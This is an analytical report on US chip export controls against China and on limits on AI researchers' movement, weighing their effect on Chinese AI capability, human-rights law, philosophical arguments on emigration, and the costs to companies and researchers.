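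Chinese laboratories denied the newest American model can still use their own models as AI researchers. An episode at OpenAI suggests that work can move quickly from one model to others. In August 2026 the company restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the affected research was using 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. OpenAI measured chip use rather than research progress, so some of the redirected work may have been less valuable.

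### What chip controls have achieved

Four years of chip controls have left China with a large shortage that outsiders can measure. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's slower and less efficient chips to American export controls.

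The gap in chip production is just as wide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028. But by then Huawei's slower processors will be a bigger constraint. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

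American policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far better than anything China can make in quantity. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. Feith (2026), a supporter of stricter controls, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that no H200s had arrived by April 2026. Feith thinks Beijing's reluctance to buy may explain this as much as American licensing does.

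Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. For about a year, a loophole also apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's best chips legally. The Commerce Department told companies on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

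Renting may matter even more than smuggling. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, but it is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. The licence rule of 19 November now covers much of this business, but it came too recently to have had much effect on the models available in December.

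### The case that chip controls have failed

Critics of chip controls can point to Moonshot's best model, which Raschka calculated was only about three months behind the leading public models. If computing power were as decisive as supporters of the controls believe, China's shortage of chips should have left it much further behind. Chinese companies found other ways to get chips, trained their models on American models' answers, and learned to get more from limited computing power.

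The controls may also have helped to create a competitor by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, the controls are now less able to stop China from training large models, though training them may still cost more and take longer.

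Feith replies that China also set out to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars, where it faced no comparable controls, so it would have tried to replace American chips anyway. Feith also argues that the smuggling and the complaints of Chinese AI companies show that the controls hurt. Both do show that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, but smuggling on the scale Feith describes is also a sign of weak enforcement. Neither the smuggling nor the complaints show how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

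The three-month lag is a poor measure of the controls for other reasons. Raschka compared models that anyone could use, so the calculation leaves out models that American companies have not released. It also put Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, about six months behind, although Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world. Chinese laboratories had less hardware than Amazon but evidently made good use of skill and of American models' answers. This is evidence that talent can replace some compute, which weakens the argument that only chips matter.

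Chinese models may be falling further behind American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months. In the newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Michael Parekh puts the earlier American lead at three to six months and attributes the change to simultaneous action against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, which the models that Chinese companies release in 2027 will test.

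Even a lead of a few months might have some value. The former official Chris McGuire told Schneider that a large lead would give the United States time to write careful rules for AI without losing its position to China. Three months is hardly enough for that, but nine might be. On current evidence, chip controls have greatly reduced China's compute and probably delayed its best models by months, but have not stopped it from building models close to the frontier. The controls could have a larger effect as research comes to depend on AI agents, which need chips to run.

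For controls on people, even the direction of the effect is often uncertain.

| Case | Target | Likely direction of effect | Duration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War controls on scientists | Rivals' missile and weapons programmes | Confinement denied rivals skills but wasted them at home; Qian's departure sped up China's missiles | Five years for Qian, decades for Soviet scientists | Moderate: detailed histories, but the outcome without the controls is unknown |
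| China Initiative and NIH investigations | Transfer of American technology to China | Lower research output in both countries, with little sign of an effect on AI | 2018 to 2022, with lasting fear among scientists | Moderate for science in general, weak for AI |
| US visa limits | Students with links to China's military; the H-1B fee aimed to protect American workers | Probably a small gain for Chinese AI and a loss for the United States | Since 2020, and often permanent for a refused student | Moderate on where researchers go, weak on capability |
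| US-person rule | China's advanced chip plants | Some delay to Chinese chipmaking | Probably months for installation and repairs, unknown beyond that | Weak: equipment controls began at almost the same time |
| China's travel limits | Leaks and recruitment of Chinese AI staff | Probably keeps some talent and secrets in China, but may discourage returns | Since early 2025 | Very weak: mostly unnamed sources, and no measured effect |
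| June 2026 order on Anthropic | Foreign military use of two models | Brief disruption at Anthropic, with no known loss to China | 18 days | Strong on who lost access, weak on research |
| Security vetting | Spies and thieves in American laboratories | Probably protects some secrets, but slows work if it excludes skilled staff | As long as the checks continue | Weak: few public cases, and companies publish little |

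## The cost to people and research, compared with chip controls

Controls on researchers harm the people they restrict. A refused visa can end a doctorate, and a refused exit permit can keep an engineer from a job, a conference or a relative abroad. Chip controls cost companies money first, though they also keep researchers from getting chips they need.

### The moral objections and the treaties behind them

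The objection with the clearest basis in law is that controls can violate the right to leave a country. It rests on three premises: everyone may leave any country, including their own; a state may restrict this right only when necessary for a purpose such as national security; and a person's valuable knowledge does not by itself make a restriction necessary. If all three hold, China may not stop an engineer from leaving merely because they are good at AI.

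The first premise comes from Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also contains the national-security exception. The third comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. Its *General Comment No. 27* (1999) interprets Article 12 to mean that a state cannot stop people from leaving merely because they hold "State secrets".

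Other objections concern how governments choose and treat the people they restrict:

- **Equal treatment.** Governments should judge people by what they have done or are likely to do. Nationality is weak evidence of either, so a ban based on it is unfair to most of those it excludes.
- **Due process.** Officials make mistakes, and often only the person affected knows the fact that would correct one. That person therefore needs to hear the reasons and have someone independent consider the reply.
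- **Academic freedom.** Science depends on researchers choosing their questions and colleagues and criticising each other's work. Limits on contact therefore also harm people who would have used the results. This is a weaker objection to secrecy inside a company, since academic freedom has never included access to a private firm's model weights.

The United States and China have accepted different parts of the law behind these objections.

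| Text | What it protects | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Article 13 | Leaving any country and returning to one's own | Not a treaty, so not binding by itself | Not a treaty, so not binding by itself |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Articles 12 and 26 | Leaving any country; equal protection regardless of national origin | Ratified in 1992 | Signed in 1998, never ratified |
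| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Article 15 | The freedom that scientific research needs | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Ratified in 2001 |

China signed the first Covenant and so agreed not to defeat its purpose, but Article 12 binds only the United States of the two. The US ratified on the understanding that people could not enforce the Covenant directly in American courts. An engineer in either country would therefore struggle to win a case based on these texts alone.

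In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the national-security exception to the right to leave a country. Sergey Soltysyak was an officer at the Baikonur launch site until 2004 and had access to top-secret results of rocket tests. He had agreed to a possible five-year limit on foreign travel in return for a 20 percent pay rise, and Russia refused him a passport when he retired. The court found that Russia had violated his right to leave, because he could have passed on what he knew without going abroad. Russia also argued that foreign agents might kidnap him, but the court called this conjecture because officials had never assessed his individual risk. According to a case summary on Lexploria, the court later applied the same reasoning to other Russians with past access to secrets.

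The court has no authority over China or the United States, and its reasoning applies better to secrets than to skills. Soltysyak could have put a launch parameter in a letter, but tacit knowledge is much harder to send. So the ruling is a strong argument against blocking a holiday or conference trip, but a weaker one against blocking a move to a rival laboratory.

### Brock and Blake on skilled emigrants

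The strongest philosophical case for keeping skilled people in their home countries concerns doctors and nurses. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock defends some limits on their emigration and Michael Blake opposes them. Their later summary in *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (Blake and Brock 2016) gives the example of Ghana, which trained 250 nurses in 2000 and lost 500 to emigration.

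Brock argues that a poor country's government trains professionals with scarce public money, and that taxpayers can fairly expect something in return. When graduates leave, the country loses that money, their services, and many of the people most able to improve its institutions. Students who accept free training in exchange for a period of service have also agreed to the terms. Brock concludes that the government may delay graduates' departure or tax their income abroad. The argument applies only to poor states with responsible and legitimate governments, and it supports a delay of a few years at most.

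Blake replies that this makes people who happened to be born in poor countries responsible for correcting global injustice. Limits on leaving may also fail, because fewer people will want training that ties them to one place. Blake's main objection is that a state may govern the people inside its borders but has no right to insist that they stay. Kolers notes in *Debating Brain Drain*, a review of the book, that Blake considers even one day's detention too long, except in an extreme emergency. But Carens argues in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate* that the two do not disagree on any important principle.

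Neither position supports China's travel limits. China is not a poor state struggling to provide basic services, and it lacks the democratic government Brock requires. Losing an AI engineer also doesn't deprive patients of care, as losing a nurse can. Brock's point about public investment still partly applies, since Chinese universities trained much of DeepSeek's team. But Beijing could recover that money through a repayment agreement, if it charged less than the Soviet education tax of 1972.

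Oberman (2016), in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, is more open to exit limits by undemocratic governments, and mentions China as a possible example of one that is competent and reducing poverty. Oberman would allow the limits only if the government can show, with convincing evidence, that they are necessary, effective and proportionate to the harm they prevent. The skilled workers must also have a duty to help their compatriots, and to stay in the country to do so. Oberman doubts that the evidence on skilled emigration is good enough anywhere to meet these conditions.

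### Refusing entry and preventing exit

International law protects leaving a country more than entering one. Article 12 gives people a right to enter only their own country, so an American consulate does not violate it by refusing a Chinese student a visa. Blake defends this difference by comparing migration to a relationship between a person and the state they want to join. That state may decline, but the home state is a third party and has no right to interfere.

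Oberman objects that people migrate to be with friends, employers and teachers, and seldom to have a relationship with a state. In one of Oberman's examples, Hasma has scarce skills, and her poor country makes her stay for two years. Nazma lacks such skills and would harm nobody by moving, but every country she wants to enter refuses her for life. On Blake's account only Hasma suffers an injustice, although Nazma seems to have the stronger complaint. The philosophy article *The Right to Emigrate* also argues that a right to leave implies a limited right to enter somewhere, because nobody can leave if no country will let them in.

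Being refused permission to leave their own country is usually worse for AI researchers than being refused a visa, because it rules out every foreign country instead of just one. A student whom the United States turns away may still go to Toronto or London. But the United States has many of the best laboratories, so losing access to it can damage a career in AI more than most other careers.

The harm also depends on what the person already has. Oberman distinguishes possibilities, which people might choose later, from attachments, such as the friends, work and community they have already chosen. A student refused a visa before starting a doctorate loses a possibility, while the doctoral student whom a consulate refused in her fifth year lost attachments, including her laboratory and the life she had built around it. Refusing someone like her is much closer to expelling a resident than to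 turning away a stranger, and should require stronger evidence.

### When a narrow limit may be justified

Supporters of controls can compare a dangerous skill to an infectious disease. A quarantine confines people who have done nothing wrong, and most people accept it because it may prevent many deaths. If a few researchers know how to build or unlock a model that could help someone cause mass harm, a government might likewise limit their travel or contacts for a time. Oberman's two conditions about duties would then matter less, because the government would be preventing harm to others rather than forcing the researchers to provide a service. The government also could not wait for proof of a leak, because nobody can take back leaked knowledge.

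Even a small reduction in risk could be worth a lot. Suppose 200 people know how to remove a dangerous model's safeguards. If limiting their travel for a year lowered the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000, it would save ten lives on average. Many people would think that a fair exchange, especially if the researchers agreed to the limits in advance and received good pay for accepting them.

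Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a government could justify almost any restriction by assuming a larger one. The comparison with quarantine suggests some limits. Doctors test for infection and release people who are no longer infectious. A government should similarly have to show that a particular person knows something dangerous, and end the restriction when that knowledge is out of date, which in AI may take only a year or so. The argument also depends on mass harm, so it would not cover a researcher whose departure would only help a foreign company build a better chatbot.

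### What the Netherlands learned from excluding Iranians

The Netherlands has tried restricting researchers by nationality, by university and by field. In 2008 it barred Iranian nationals from its research reactors, and from sensitive studies unless the intelligence services cleared them. The government said a UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme required this. *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) recounts that scholars with both Dutch and Iranian nationality sued, and that the Supreme Court ruled in December 2012 that the state had discriminated against them. *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (DutchNews.nl, 2012) reports that the court found the government's defence unconvincing because other countries had carried out the sanctions without singling out Iranians.

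In 2019 the Dutch government introduced individual screening for research that might help Iran's missile programme. It promised to assess people of every nationality, but Iranian researchers waited more than nine months for a decision. *How to keep out foreign researchers?*, Slegers's investigation for Dutch public broadcasting, found that some lost their contracts while they waited. Research groups at three technical universities then stopped hiring Iranians because they could not keep a post open for so long. The screening therefore excluded Iranians much as the ban that the court had struck down did.

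The University of Twente went further in 2020 and refused to hire anyone who had ever studied at certain Iranian universities, including the highly regarded Sharif University. After criticism, it changed the rule in 2021 to cover current ties and research with military uses. The Dutch government's current rules restrict listed fields, such as certain student rocket projects, and let individuals apply for an exemption.

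### One test for three controls

The UN committee's comment and Oberman's conditions suggest asking four questions about any control: whether the threat is real, whether the control is likely to reduce it, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the person can challenge the decision. Amnesty International's *Freedom of movement under international law* cites principles under which the state must justify a limit and let people challenge its misuse. The Covenant requires this only for the rights it protects, which do not include entering a foreign country, but the four questions are still a reasonable test of whether a visa policy is fair and sensible.

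Suppose Chinese officials refuse to let a senior researcher at a private company attend a conference in Singapore. Foreign companies do recruit Chinese staff, so there is some threat, but keeping the researcher at home would only partly reduce it. Officials could instead require a report after the trip, forbid taking a work laptop, or limit in advance what the researcher may discuss. China's advice of early 2025 was a milder measure of this kind. The approval system has no published rules or appeal procedure, so the refusal clearly fails the test.

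Some related practices also resemble abuses that the UN Human Rights Committee listed, such as requiring an employer's support for a passport application or restricting family members who want to travel together. The committee also said that a state must protect free movement from private interference, so Beijing would still be responsible if it left companies to hold the passports. An exit ban under Order No. 841 would be easier to defend if officials had good evidence that the person had broken export law. Even then, the ban should have an end date, and officials should tell the person the reasons for it.

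**An American visa refusal based on a university.** A consulate might refuse a visa to a Harbin Institute of Technology graduate who wants to study speech recognition. Some graduates of such universities do work on weapons, so the threat is real, but the refusal probably does little to weaken Chinese AI and may strengthen it. Officials could instead ask about current ties, as Twente eventually did. The applicant also has almost no way to appeal, since American courts rarely review a consulate's decision. In the Netherlands, applicants could appeal with help from their professors, and judges were more willing to overturn refusals in subjects such as mathematics than in nuclear physics. The American policy therefore also fails as a general rule, though refusing someone known to work at a missile laboratory could pass.

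**Vetting by role.** An AI company could investigate everyone who can copy a model's weights, whatever their nationality. Employees have committed thefts, so the threat is real, and limiting who can copy weights directly reduces it. The measure is also narrow, since a person who fails the vetting can still leave the country, work elsewhere and perhaps keep a different job at the company. The UN committee cited restrictions on entering military zones as an example of a limit that could be acceptable, and restricting access to a server that holds dangerous weights is fairly similar.

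Background checks are the only one of the three measures that can pass in their usual form, and only if the company gives reasons and lets someone independent review them. The Dutch experience suggests they also need a deadline. If a check takes nine months, managers will avoid candidates who seem likely to need a long one. Innocent people with family abroad already face more false alarms. A company could reduce the problem by paying new staff to do less sensitive work while they wait.

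### What chip controls cost companies

When the US government forbids sales to a Chinese company, the first costs fall on American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to US export control lists with similar companies whose customers were not. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what overall market movements would have predicted. These suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly.

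The American suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the government intended, but they also dropped other Chinese customers, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods. Three years later, the suppliers had not replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home and bought more from foreign companies that the controls did not cover. American suppliers therefore lost sales even when the Chinese buyers found substitutes.

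The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not lost sales or a cost to taxpayers. The study also covers controls on many technologies, so it does not give the cost of the AI chip rules alone.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a much more extreme case, in which American companies lose all their chip sales to China. They would lose about $77 billion in revenue in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. Losses under a ban limited to listed companies would be about a tenth as large. ITIF, which wants the government to minimize such controls, assumes that companies spend a constant share of revenue on research and that foreign competitors take the lost sales.

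Both assumptions are doubtful for AI chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found higher research spending and more patent applications among those affected by export controls. The sample is small, and a booming industry might have raised its research spending anyway, but the result is evidence that export controls don't automatically reduce research. American rules also stop many foreign companies from supplying replacements for the blocked AI chips.

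Nvidia's recent results show how much demand outside China can reduce the cost of chip controls. The company sold $2.4 billion of American-approved AI chips to China in one quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. Yet its total quarterly revenue rose by 103 percent, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper. Nvidia might have earned more with free access to China, but the controls hardly seem to have left it short of money for research. Smaller suppliers of ordinary parts have a stronger case that the controls hurt them, because they have fewer other customers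 waiting.

### What they cost researchers abroad

Chip controls also harm researchers, including many who have nothing to do with weapons or frontier models. Of the 732 Chinese organisations that Crosignani and colleagues found on American control lists, 235 were universities and other institutions. Listing a university can make it harder for all its laboratories, even medical ones, to buy American equipment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, and describes how Chinese developers responded with models that need less compute. Researchers elsewhere benefit when those models are free to download.

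The disadvantage grows if a laboratory cannot replace its chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) documents rapid growth in the speed and memory of Nvidia's chips, and examines the gap that export controls could create for users who cannot buy them. A university group with old chips can still do useful work on small models, but will find it harder to repeat or check the results of companies with new ones.

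Controls can also make research less open. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes China's growing secrecy mainly to earlier American restrictions, which often followed announcements of new machines, and suggests that the chip controls may have increased it. Foreign scientists and the governments tracking China's progress lost a source of information.

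Researchers in countries that are not American rivals can also lose access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to many countries, including India and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. If the rule had stayed in place, a Swiss university might have had to compete with commercial data centres for chips under the national cap, even though the policy was aimed mostly at China.

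Chip controls affect many more people than an exit ban or a visa rule, but usually do each of them less harm. A Chinese biologist with slower chips can keep her job, see her family, and perhaps work with a foreign laboratory that has better ones. But she has little chance to challenge the control, since it is normally the exporter who applies for a licence. Visa and travel limits do more personal harm, and their effect on capability is much less certain.

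Governments can also reduce the harm from chip controls without giving them up. They could let universities rent a limited amount of compute for named projects, require the cloud company to keep records, and cut off access if someone used the compute to train a model for the military. A small medical or climate project would need far less compute than training a frontier model.
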